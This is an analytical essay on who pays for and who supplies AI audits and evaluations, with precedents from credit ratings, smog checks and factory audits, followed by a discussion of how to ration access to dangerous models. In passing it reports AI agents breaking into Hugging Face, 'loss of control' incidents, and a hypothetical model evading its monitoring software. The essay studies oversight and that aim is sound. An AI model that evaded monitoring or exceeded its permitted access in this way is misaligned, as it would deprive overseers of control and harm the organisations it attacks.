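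In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute Becker and Milbourn's main result. Once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. Becker and Milbourn had tried to address this problem by predicting each industry's later Fitch share from its 1995 share alone, but that works only if the 1995 share has no other connection with later ratings. Research on government bonds is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, another agency, gained share. Credit ratings therefore provide better evidence that it matters who pays than that competition makes ratings worse.

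### Smog checks in New York and Chile

Car emissions tests provide more evidence on competition. Many governments license private garages to carry them out. Drivers want to pass, and most of the harm from a dirty exhaust falls on other people. For *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder surveyed state websites and found that 27 American states licensed competing private firms, 11 ran the stations themselves, one did both and one licensed a private monopoly.

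*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so stations can't compete by charging less. Most stations also repair cars, and a driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. After adjusting for mileage, location, year and model of car, the study found that each extra station within 0.2 miles raised the chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 7% of cars failed, each extra station turned roughly one failure in 80 into a pass.

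Cars in busy areas might be in better condition, so the study looked at where the effect was strongest. One comparison depends on a common way to cheat, in which a mechanic clears the fault codes in a car's computer. The car then needs some driving before its self-checks are ready again. State rules let cars from 1996 to 2000 take the test with two self-checks incomplete but allowed newer cars only one, so the trick worked better on the older cars.

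| Group | Change in pass rate for each extra nearby station (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Cars from 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | about 0 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | about 0 |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |
| Stations that test only their own fleet | −0.82 |

This pattern fits leniency well. Competition mattered for the cars that were easier to cheat on, for drivers who were more likely to switch stations, and for new stations that needed customers. Fleet stations don't compete for customers, so nearby rivals should have had no effect on them, but their pass rates fell where there were more stations. Fleets in dense areas may differ in some way the study didn't measure, which makes them an imperfect comparison.

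Pierce and Snyder looked for leniency in the test readings. The number of readings dropped abruptly at the legal limit. When the state tightened the limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed straight away, though owners could hardly have repaired so many cars so quickly.

The effect in New York was only one failure in 80, but New York may have been the wrong place to look for a large one. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studies Chile, where a single company served about half of the local markets in the sample. The government decides through public tenders when another company may enter. The paper uses 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to compare the same cars and companies before and after a rival arrived.

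The pass rate for the whole inspection, which covers safety as well as emissions, rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions alone rose by about 5 points from an average of 90%, so companies rejected half as many dirty cars as before. The increase began at least six months before the rival opened, perhaps because companies wanted a reputation for easy passes by the time customers had a choice. The increase was largest when a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little. The New York method found almost no effect in Santiago, which already had several competitors, even though emissions readings there clustered suspiciously below the limits.

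Barahona and colleagues also used data from air-quality monitors, which the inspectors couldn't manipulate. The monitors recorded about 20% more fine-particle pollution after a new competitor entered. The government mostly added competitors where the number of cars was growing, which also increases pollution, so competition may not account for the full 20%. But gradual growth in the number of cars wouldn't explain why the same car became more likely to pass.

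They recommend giving each area to one company, chosen by tender, as Spain, Portugal and Ireland already do. Companies would still compete for the contract, but drivers couldn't choose the company most likely to pass them. In Chile, competition had done little to improve service except make inspections 26% shorter, and the shorter inspections may only have been less careful.

If AI audits work the same way, licensing five IVOs instead of fifty won't prevent leniency if Calder can still choose among them. A single auditor wouldn't be tempted to go easy on Calder to win its business. But car inspection is a settled procedure, while AI evaluators are still working out what to test, and a monopoly might have little reason to improve its methods. Barahona and colleagues also suggest keeping several companies, assigning each driver to one, and taxing drivers who switch. Applied to AI, this would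 resemble California's proposal to assign auditors, though a developer facing a delayed release might gladly pay the tax.

### Who pays, and who visits the factory

Companies that buy goods from factories abroad often rely on private auditors to check working conditions. *Monitoring global supply chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when the team had less training or experience, when all its members were men, or when one of them had audited the factory before.

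The result on payment fits the evidence from credit ratings, but it could also arise because buyers pay for audits of the factories they distrust. Suppose those factories have ten violations each, while the factories that pay for their own audits have six. Audits paid for by buyers would then report more violations even if every auditor found all of them. Comparing factories of similar size in the same country and industry rules this out only if buyers' suspicions don't depend on anything else. A returning auditor might also find fewer violations because the factory had fixed them after the last visit.

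The result on training is harder to attribute to differences between factories. Better-trained teams would have to visit worse factories, which could happen if the auditing company sends its best people to difficult cases, but there is no obvious reason it would happen everywhere. The result also suggests a problem separate from leniency, since an auditor with every reason to be honest can still miss a locked fire exit or a second set of payroll records. If Calder's audit team didn't know which records to ask for, changing who pays for the audit wouldn't fix that.

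### Where private certification worked better

Private assessors have also done well, sometimes without any legal backing. In 1909 John Moody published a book that graded most listed American railroad bonds. No regulation used his grades, and public information could largely explain them. Even so, *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that when he graded a bond lower than its market price implied, investors demanded a higher yield, evidently because they valued his judgment.

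Competition can improve quality too. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that ratings of insurance companies became more informative after S&P entered a market that had only one rating agency. They also cite evidence that competition improved the work of stock analysts. Analysts earn their money indirectly from the investors who use their advice. They also make short-term predictions, so customers soon find out who was wrong, but a bond rating may take ten or twenty years to prove right or wrong.

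Product-safety laboratories are a more encouraging example for AI because the manufacturer usually pays them. Many American workplaces must use electrical equipment certified by a private laboratory that the federal workplace safety agency recognises. The agency requires these laboratories to be independent of manufacturers and expects them to inspect factories after certification. Phones and other radio devices are certified under a similar system, in which private certifiers must also re-test some of the products they have approved.

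Cheating by these laboratories is easier to detect than cheating by smog-check stations. A second smog inspector can rarely prove that the first one cheated, because a car has one owner and its condition changes. But a kettle or a phone comes in thousands of nearly identical copies, so a rival, a journalist or the government can buy one and repeat the test. A failure then embarrasses the laboratory as well as the manufacturer. As Weil pointed out, buyers' own safety is also at stake, so they have a reason to prefer a strict laboratory.

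Outsiders can repeat tests on Calder's general tier in much the same way, but not on its restricted tier or its unreleased models. Private certification therefore looks most promising for the general tier.

### Which industries use public auditors

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared auditing in nine industries to work out what governments should do themselves. The cases, most of them American, include aircraft, medical software, cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, radio devices and companies' annual reports.

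The study scored each industry on how severe and uncertain its risks are, how hard claims are to verify, how sensitive the information is, and how few companies dominate the market. Public bodies tend to do more of the auditing where these scores are high, as in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Private auditors do more where tests are standardised, mistakes do less harm, and there are more audits than a government could easily carry out, as with radio devices and annual reports.

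On this basis, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in evaluating the most serious risks from AI models, especially when the work requires access to a model's internal workings or to information that could help an attacker. Private firms under public oversight could audit developers' management and security and run standard benchmarks. In a market the size of the United States, the public bodies might need hundreds of staff for their share of the work, many of them specialists. Specialists make up more than 70% of the auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration.

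The study acknowledges that it describes who does the auditing, not whether the audits work. It assumes that a regime works well if its auditors suit the industry. Smog checks cast doubt on that assumption. They are numerous and standardised, features that favour private auditors, yet private stations in New York and Chile passed cars that should have failed. Standardisation makes cheating easier to detect, but only if somebody looks for it. The recommendation on the gravest risks holds up better, because a private auditor of an unreleased model would face the same pressure to please its client, and its work would be much harder for outsiders to repeat.

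### Hiring tools in New York City

The closest precedent for mandatory AI audits is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. It covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The audit compares how often the tool favours applicants of different sexes and ethnic groups. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool, but the law sets no passing score for the audit.

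In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs, since it applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if its output is the only factor in the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a human conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test and don't have to tell anyone, so an outsider can't distinguish an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

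An employer with a biased tool also has a reason not to publish an audit, because the audit could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, while the fine for a first violation is at most $500.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

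The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in the law's first two years. The city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the test calls made by the Comptroller's staff. Fixing the helpline would solve only part of the problem, because applicants who receive no notice may not know that software ranked them. Requiring every large employer to publish either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool would help more. Investigators could then check the statements, and an employer that published nothing would clearly be breaking the law.

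## How AI audits and evaluations were bought in 2025 and 2026

Developers of the most capable AI models have mostly bought audits and evaluations voluntarily, so they have also chosen the assessors and negotiated the terms. New York's employers, by contrast, are required by law to buy an audit. Few outsiders paid attention to the developers' deals until July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the autumn, the largest developers and the White House were all seeking help from a handful of small evaluators.

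### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues (January 2026) grade audits by how much confidence a reader can place in them, using what they call AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels differ mainly in how much the auditors have to take on trust.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the developer and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues place the best existing practice at this level and recommend it as a baseline for frontier developers. An AAL-2 audit covers the whole company, and auditors see more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. Auditors at AAL-3 make even fewer assumptions, and at AAL-4 they can rule out any important deception by the developer. Nobody yet has the technical and organisational means to carry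 out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

Suppose Calder claims that its model never tried to get around its monitoring software while Calder's own staff were using it. (Calder and the details of these audits are invented.) An AAL-1 auditor might spend two weeks testing the model and reading Calder's summary of the monitoring logs. An AAL-2 auditor might spend two months, pick its own sample of raw logs and question the engineers who kept them. At AAL-3, the auditor might also compare the logs with the data centre's records to check whether any were missing. An AAL-4 auditor would need evidence that Calder's managers couldn't have faked even if they had all conspired.

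Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. They also want auditors to combine occasional deep reviews of a company's management with extra reviews after a release or an incident, and with automated monitoring in between. A developer that bought all this would be buying something more like an ongoing service than a single report.

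More access doesn't improve the underlying tests. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems. He says it is very hard to ensure that results reveal much about a model outside the settings in which evaluators tested it. An AAL-2 auditor could therefore confirm that Calder ran every test it claimed to run and still not know how the model will behave in other settings.

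Many of the people who wrote the four levels work for organisations that would supply the audits, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the insurance startup AIUC. They know the work better than almost anyone, but they stand to gain if developers have to buy more audits.

### Results that stay with the developer

In 2025 the data company Scale AI agreed to develop tests with the US government's AI Safety Institute. According to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, developers of any size could have Scale test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the government. This is convenient for a developer that wants to find its own model's faults, but much less useful to anyone else, because developers have more reason to share good results than bad ones.

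Google tried a more elaborate arrangement with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the non-profit that Miles Brundage runs. Evaluators usually worry that a developer will see their questions and train its next model on them, while developers worry that someone will copy the model. To address both worries, the two sides first agreed on the code that would run the test, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's encrypted model then went into a sealed-off part of Google's hardware, which could prove that it was running the agreed code. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade its run.

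AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and no safety score for the model was published. The method gives a developer one less way to prepare for the test, and such preparation had looked like one of the harder problems with attestations. But a bank choosing between models learned nothing from the test about whether Google's was safe.

### Evaluators move in

Tests on a finished model come too late to catch what it does inside the company. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, made this point in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), saying that public release was no longer the important barrier to harm. Some evaluators therefore want to test models during training. To do this, they would need to be *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to internal models, records or staff.

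The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was an early trial of outside review. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two of them from METR, on site for two days and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers had far too much material to read themselves, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

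On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, with "employee-like access". Later that month, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord. One of its voluntary pledges is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices, NPR reports. The signatories did not have to accept a particular auditor or show it anything specific.

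Anthropic moved first, announcing on 18 September that Accenture, a consulting company, would test its models and safeguards through an AI business called Faculty. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company will put in at least $1 billion over five years. That money is for building capacity, so it isn't the price of an audit. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for its work, though it would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term.

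Accenture has plenty of other business with Anthropic. It already had the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The two companies also work together to sell AI to banks, health companies and governments, according to Anthropic's announcement of the partnership. A harsh report could therefore endanger this business as well as the evaluation fee, and embarrass Accenture in front of clients to whom it had recommended Claude.

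METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, and it was in talks in September to use its own funds to try out parts of embedded evaluation at Anthropic. It took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry other than credits for AI processing.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations, which it set out in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They differ a great deal:

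- Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months. It will check four claims: that training didn't reward models for working against OpenAI, that tough tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI would notice if they planned to.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries tasks and earns rewards for success. It can choose its own priorities within that run.
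- Transluce has about six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's own tests are good enough.
- Goodfire will study the model's internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems.

These details come from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, which collected the announcements. If all six members of Apollo's team work full-time, they will spend roughly 500 working days at OpenAI, compared with 18 on site for the Hugging Face inquiry. That is a big improvement, even with the restrictions described below.

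It is still unclear who pays for some of this work. METR's policy rules out a fee. OpenAI supplies Apollo and Transluce with tools and computing power, but neither Mother Jones nor ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported whether OpenAI also pays Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire in cash. OpenAI could clear this up for people who rely on the firms' reports by publishing the fees, even if they are zero.

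| Arrangement | Who pays | Access | Publication | Possible conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's, with details still open | No standard yet for what Accenture reports | Large customer and business partner |
| METR at Anthropic (in talks in September) | METR | Not settled | Not settled | Critics cite METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff |
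| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI supplies computing; no fee reported | Selected models, training data and approved staff | Two reports, after redaction | Relies on OpenAI for access and computing |
| METR at OpenAI | METR takes no money from AI companies | Models and records from one training run | After redaction | A second, broader assessment awaits OpenAI's agreement |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI supplies computing; no fee reported | Selected models, tests and approved staff | Nothing public about internal-only models | A follow-on with broader access planned for 2027 |
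| Goodfire at OpenAI | No fee reported | Internal signals during training | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Sells technology to developers; reported takeover talks with OpenAI |

OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but the two failed to agree, according to a report in The Information relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. Anthropic had invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. An assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, so Goodfire's work is better thought of as a technical service than as an audit.

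### Access is also a payment

An evaluator can refuse a developer's money and still depend on the developer. Suppose a non-profit tests Calder's models for free and raises $10 million a year, of which $6 million comes from donors who give because it can examine unreleased models. If Calder is the only developer that gives it this access, Calder can cost it $6 million a year by ending the access. In the earlier deterrence condition, this loss belongs in *G*, the evaluator's gain from going easy, just as a $6 million contract would. A ban on paying for favourable findings wouldn't help because Calder never pays the evaluator.

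METR needs developers' permission for some of its tests. Its *Featured Research* page lists its tests of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships with the developers, and its tests of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen as having no company involvement. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so METR didn't need permission to test them. It could also have tested GPT-5 through an ordinary account, but only after its release.

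The OpenAI agreements are short, and two of them may be followed by a later assessment with broader terms. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the first six weeks with about eight more in early 2027. METR's second assessment depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope. Starting small makes sense for an untried arrangement, but it also means that Transluce and METR will write their first reports while hoping for better access next time, much like an auditor hoping for another contract.

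A developer could give up most of this power in the contract. If Calder guaranteed access for three years and could end it only after a serious security breach, the evaluator would lose much less by writing an unwelcome report in the first year. A law could go further by making audits compulsory, as the court order in Gujarat did. So far, Anthropic and OpenAI can both decide for themselves whether to continue.

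### The Forum's conditions and the terms on offer

On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group that includes Transluce, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions. Evaluators should be independent and control what they write. Each developer should have several evaluators with different expertise. Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and findings. They should be protected from retaliation, including through funding that continues after an unflattering report. They should have the same access as a developer's own highly trusted employees.

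OpenAI does well on variety, since its four assessors look at different problems. The Accenture deal does badly on independence, because the letter says evaluators shouldn't have "other significant commercial business" with the developer. Goodfire may breach the same condition, because it sells its technology to developers.

Publication terms vary. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removals affect its conclusions, which at least warns the reader. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders have no other way to examine. The Forum would allow only temporary redactions, to protect interests such as security and trade secrets.

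OpenAI had also asked in September for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, one of the principles reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is normal for a flaw that criminals could use, but it makes less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because publishing that wouldn't help an attacker.

The assessments fall furthest short on access. Apollo may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and if anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values conversations with staff because "they help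 you find your blind spots". Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is arguably an embedded evaluator's main job.

Apollo's terms also limit when an evaluator can publish what employees say. Suppose a Calder engineer tells an evaluator that someone switched off the monitoring software for a week. The evaluator could publish this only if Calder formally confirmed it or the evaluator could establish it independently, perhaps from the logs. If Calder refused to confirm it, the evaluator could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing but not whether it was serious. The rule protects Calder from rumours, and one refusal in a report might look bad enough to discourage further refusals. But an evaluator can ask Calder to confirm only what employees are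 willing to say.

OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety that autumn. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says that they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, the firings may have made other employees less willing to speak to assessors. In its letter, the Forum asks for protection for evaluators but says little about the staff they need to hear from.

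OpenAI told its critics that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. No binding standard exists, but the Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, and some evaluators had already begun to use its standard terms, AEF-1. The November terms also don't meet a standard that Altman himself had set. They still look like a reasonable first step, provided that the next agreements are longer and broader.

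### Donors, pools and governments

METR refuses developers' money, but Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who studies AI and its critics, argued in November that donors create dependence too (*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, 2026). He writes that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that set up evaluators, and that people move between the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who co-founded AIUC and was a founding adviser to Transluce.

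Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded a charity that funded the companies' inspectors. METR's own test for conflicts of interest is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less, and he thinks many would.

The links he points to show that influence is possible, but they don't show that any evaluator has changed a finding because of them. He accepts this, but says the structure and the public's trust in it matter more than anyone's intentions. The evidence from bond ratings and factory audits also concerns assessors paid by the companies they assess or by those companies' customers. A donor with a stake in Anthropic has a less direct connection, and might prefer a favorable report on Anthropic but has no routine way to reward one.

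Donors probably have more influence over which dangers get tested. Much of the money comes from people associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations and has long worried about AI catastrophes. Some evaluators have faced attacks over these ties, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Donors who fear catastrophe might want alarming results, while those who own shares in AI companies might want reassuring ones. Risks that interest no funder, such as fraud or biased medical chatbots, could get less attention than they deserve.

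Pooled funding from a levy would address part of this, because neither developers nor donors would decide which evaluator got paid. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the developer. But nobody has set up a pool for frontier evaluations, and Anthropic said it was paying Accenture itself in the meantime because the work was urgent. Urgency is a fair reason to pay somebody now, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should pay one of its biggest business partners.

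Government funding can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "hoax". An evaluator that relied on his administration's budget might be reluctant to report evidence of those risks. A pool with several funders and multi-year grants would be harder for any one funder to control, but evaluators could still be denied access if developers weren't required to provide it.

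### How much supply there is, and what it costs

Funding has started to arrive quickly. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Its contributions for all of 2024 were $13.6 million. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. In October 2024, for example, the Audacious Project, a funding initiative, committed about $38 million to a joint project by METR and the research institute RAND (RAND, 2024), almost three times the contributions METR received that year.

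Vals AI, a for-profit company that measures how well AI models do the work of particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million in August. Its investors presumably expect customers to pay for the results. Comparing models for a law firm or a bank is an easier business than looking for dangers to the public, because the customer gets most of the benefit.

Evaluators have more trouble finding staff than money. CNBC reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Developers compete for the same specialists and also have few of them. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* gives an outside estimate of 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. The estimate relies on public profiles, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called it too low without offering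 their own figures. Even if the true number is three times as high, an evaluator that wants to hire 50 experienced people will have to take many of them from the companies it evaluates. Those recruits may bring useful knowledge, but they may also have friends at their former employers and own shares in them.

The wider industry looks much bigger. The UK government's 2024 market study, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in Britain, with an estimated 12,572 employees, though only 84 of the firms specialised in it. In 2022, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini listed 189 organisations that audited algorithms or did closely related work. Most such firms check things like hiring software or data protection. A buyer could get many quotes for auditing a chatbot's privacy policy but only a few for searching the records of a frontier training run.

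Published costs vary just as widely. Kapoor and colleagues reported in 2025 that 21,730 automated runs of AI agents on standard tests cost them about $40,000, or less than $2 each. METR's single inquiry at OpenAI used ten times that much processing, partly because AI agents did the reading that three people couldn't. Some tests also need expensive materials. One evaluator told Axios that to test whether a model could exploit unpublished software flaws, his team would have to buy them for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Ten such flaws would cost between $500,000 and $1 million, not including labor.

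### What the money signals

None of these sums is based on an estimate of the harm that evaluations prevent. The Anthropic and Accenture figure is a round number for future investment, and METR's total depends on what its donors believe and can afford. The sums are evidence that somebody wants evaluations, but people could spend the same amounts for several different reasons.

Reassuring investors is an obvious reason to fund evaluations. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and experts told the Associated Press that calls for caution could appeal to investors. An announcement of $1 billion for independent evaluation helps reassure them immediately, long before anyone knows whether the evaluators found anything. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. That is a reasonable defence of its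 sincerity, though the company could be sincere and also want to reassure investors.

Legal pressure probably explains some of the timing. Shortly before OpenAI announced its four agreements, California sued the company, alleging a "loss of control" in about 80 incidents. OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord. State laws on independent verification organizations were also on the way. A company in that position would want to show that outsiders were checking its work, even if it expected them to find nothing new.

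A shortage of trained people raises spending on audits and evaluations without making them more valuable. If Calder pays $800,000 for a test that cost $400,000 a year earlier, the reason may be that only two firms can do it and both are busy. Some of the new money for METR, and much of the investment by Anthropic and Accenture, may be a response to the shortage.

OpenAI's reported offer for Goodfire is the best evidence that a developer values an evaluator's skills for their own sake. OpenAI was apparently willing to pay more than $5 billion, four times Goodfire's valuation that February, for technology that could help it understand its own models. But most of the benefit would have gone to OpenAI. METR's findings are more useful to everyone else, yet it investigated the Hugging Face attack without a fee.

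## Pricing and rationing access to powerful models

When a developer sells access to a model, the customer who offers the most may also be the one who would do the most harm. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore use approval more than price to decide who gets their models' most dangerous abilities. (The sums in the Calder examples are still invented.)

### When the highest bidder is the wrong customer

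Suppose Calder has one place left in its restricted tier, where the model will write attack code. A small hospital wants the place for a month to look for security holes in its own network. It would pay at most $3,000, but its repairs would also save patients, insurers and neighbouring clinics $40,000. A ransomware gang, which locks other people's computers and demands money to release them, would pay up to $2 million for the place and do $50 million of damage.

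In a second-price auction, the gang would win and pay only $3,000. The bids omit all the harm the gang would do and nearly all the good the hospital would do.

Even honest bids can be misleading. A security firm might pay $50,000 a month for access that its rivals don't have, because it could take their clients, but only $8,000 if they had it too. If Calder auctioned a handful of places, much of the money would come from firms trying to get ahead of one another, so the price would be a poor measure of how many flaws they would fix.

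### Four ways to sell the restricted tier

The simplest approach is to charge every buyer the same price. Suppose a hospital and a gang both want access to a model. At $5,000 only the gang buys, and at $1,000 both do. Because the gang will always pay more than the hospital, no single price admits the hospital and keeps out the gang.

Calder could instead offer versions at different prices and let customers choose. Sellers have long used such menus to sort customers by how much they will pay. In 1849 the French engineer Jules Dupuit explained why some railways ran third-class carriages without roofs. A roof cost little, but passengers who could afford second class would have travelled third if it had been comfortable. Calder could sell a small monthly allowance for $500 and a large one for $5,000. The hospital could then afford the small one, but the gang could buy either.

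To sort customers by intention, a version of the model has to come with a condition that bothers criminals more than honest customers. Calder could keep a record of every session for a month, or return only suggested repairs to code that the customer owns. The hospital would lose little from either condition, while the gang would lose most of what it wanted. But if Calder also sold a version without these conditions, the gang would buy that one, even at a higher price.

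A third option is to charge applicants for the expected harm, following the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 for taxing activities that harm other people. If 1 applicant in 10,000 is malicious and would cause $50 million of harm, the expected harm is $5,000 per applicant. A pollution tax can work well because a regulator can measure each factory's emissions, but Calder can't tell the applicants apart, so it has to charge everyone the average. The hospital would be overcharged by $5,000, so it leaves, while the gang pays $5,000 for access that lets it do $50 million of damage.

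The charge also raises the expected harm per customer. Suppose the honest applicants' valuations are spread evenly between zero and $20,000. A $5,000 charge drives away a quarter of them but not the attacker, so the expected harm per remaining customer rises to about $6,700. Raising the charge to match drives away more honest customers and raises the expected harm again. The charge equals the expected harm only at $10,000, when half the honest customers have left. If the highest honest valuation were $18,000, no charge would cover the expected harm, and the market would collapse much as Akerlof's used-car market does.

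Charging Calder would work better. If an insurer or the government charged Calder $5,000 per customer, and cut the fee to $500 if it kept out nine in ten attackers, Calder would have a good reason to check its applicants. It could then pass on only $500 to the hospital.

Calder's fourth option is to check applicants' identity or purpose. A check that stops 90% of malicious applicants prevents $4,500 of expected harm per applicant, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that, including the benefit lost when it rejects honest applicants. Suppose the check costs $300 per applicant to run, and an honest applicant's access is worth an average of $20,000 to everyone concerned. If the check wrongly rejects 5% of honest applicants, the lost benefit averages $1,000 per applicant. The total cost is then $1,300, for a net gain of $3,200. If the check rejects more than 21% of honest applicants, its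 cost exceeds the harm it prevents.

The gain is that large only if rejected attackers can't get an equally good model elsewhere. If half of them can, the check prevents only $2,250 of harm per applicant, which is still more than the check costs.

Even so, Calder might not run the check. Suppose it earns $4,000 from each customer and would have to pay for a tenth of any harm. For each applicant, the check would save Calder $450 in payments for harm, but cost it $300 to run and another $200 in lost sales. Calder would be $50 better off per applicant without the check, although everyone together would be $3,200 worse off.

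### What a check can't establish

A tester hired by a hospital to break into its network types much the same commands as a criminal. The tester has the hospital's permission, which Calder can ask to see. But Calder can't verify what an approved customer will do next month, which is the part of their purpose that matters most.

Identity is easier to check, but checking it gives less assurance than it seems to. When OpenAI began asking some developers for official identification, an analyst told IT Brew (2025) that the process verified organisations but not their individual users. OpenAI says in *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, an application form for companies, that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

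A richer attacker can also prepare better. The gang could spend $50,000 on a company with a website, an office and two years of accounts. If Calder responded by demanding more paperwork, the hospital would probably give up before the gang did. Calder would do better to ask for evidence that money can't easily buy, such as a health regulator's confirmation that the hospital exists, or a long record of reporting flaws responsibly. A new security firm would find such evidence harder to supply than an established one.

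### OpenAI's trusted access and Daybreak

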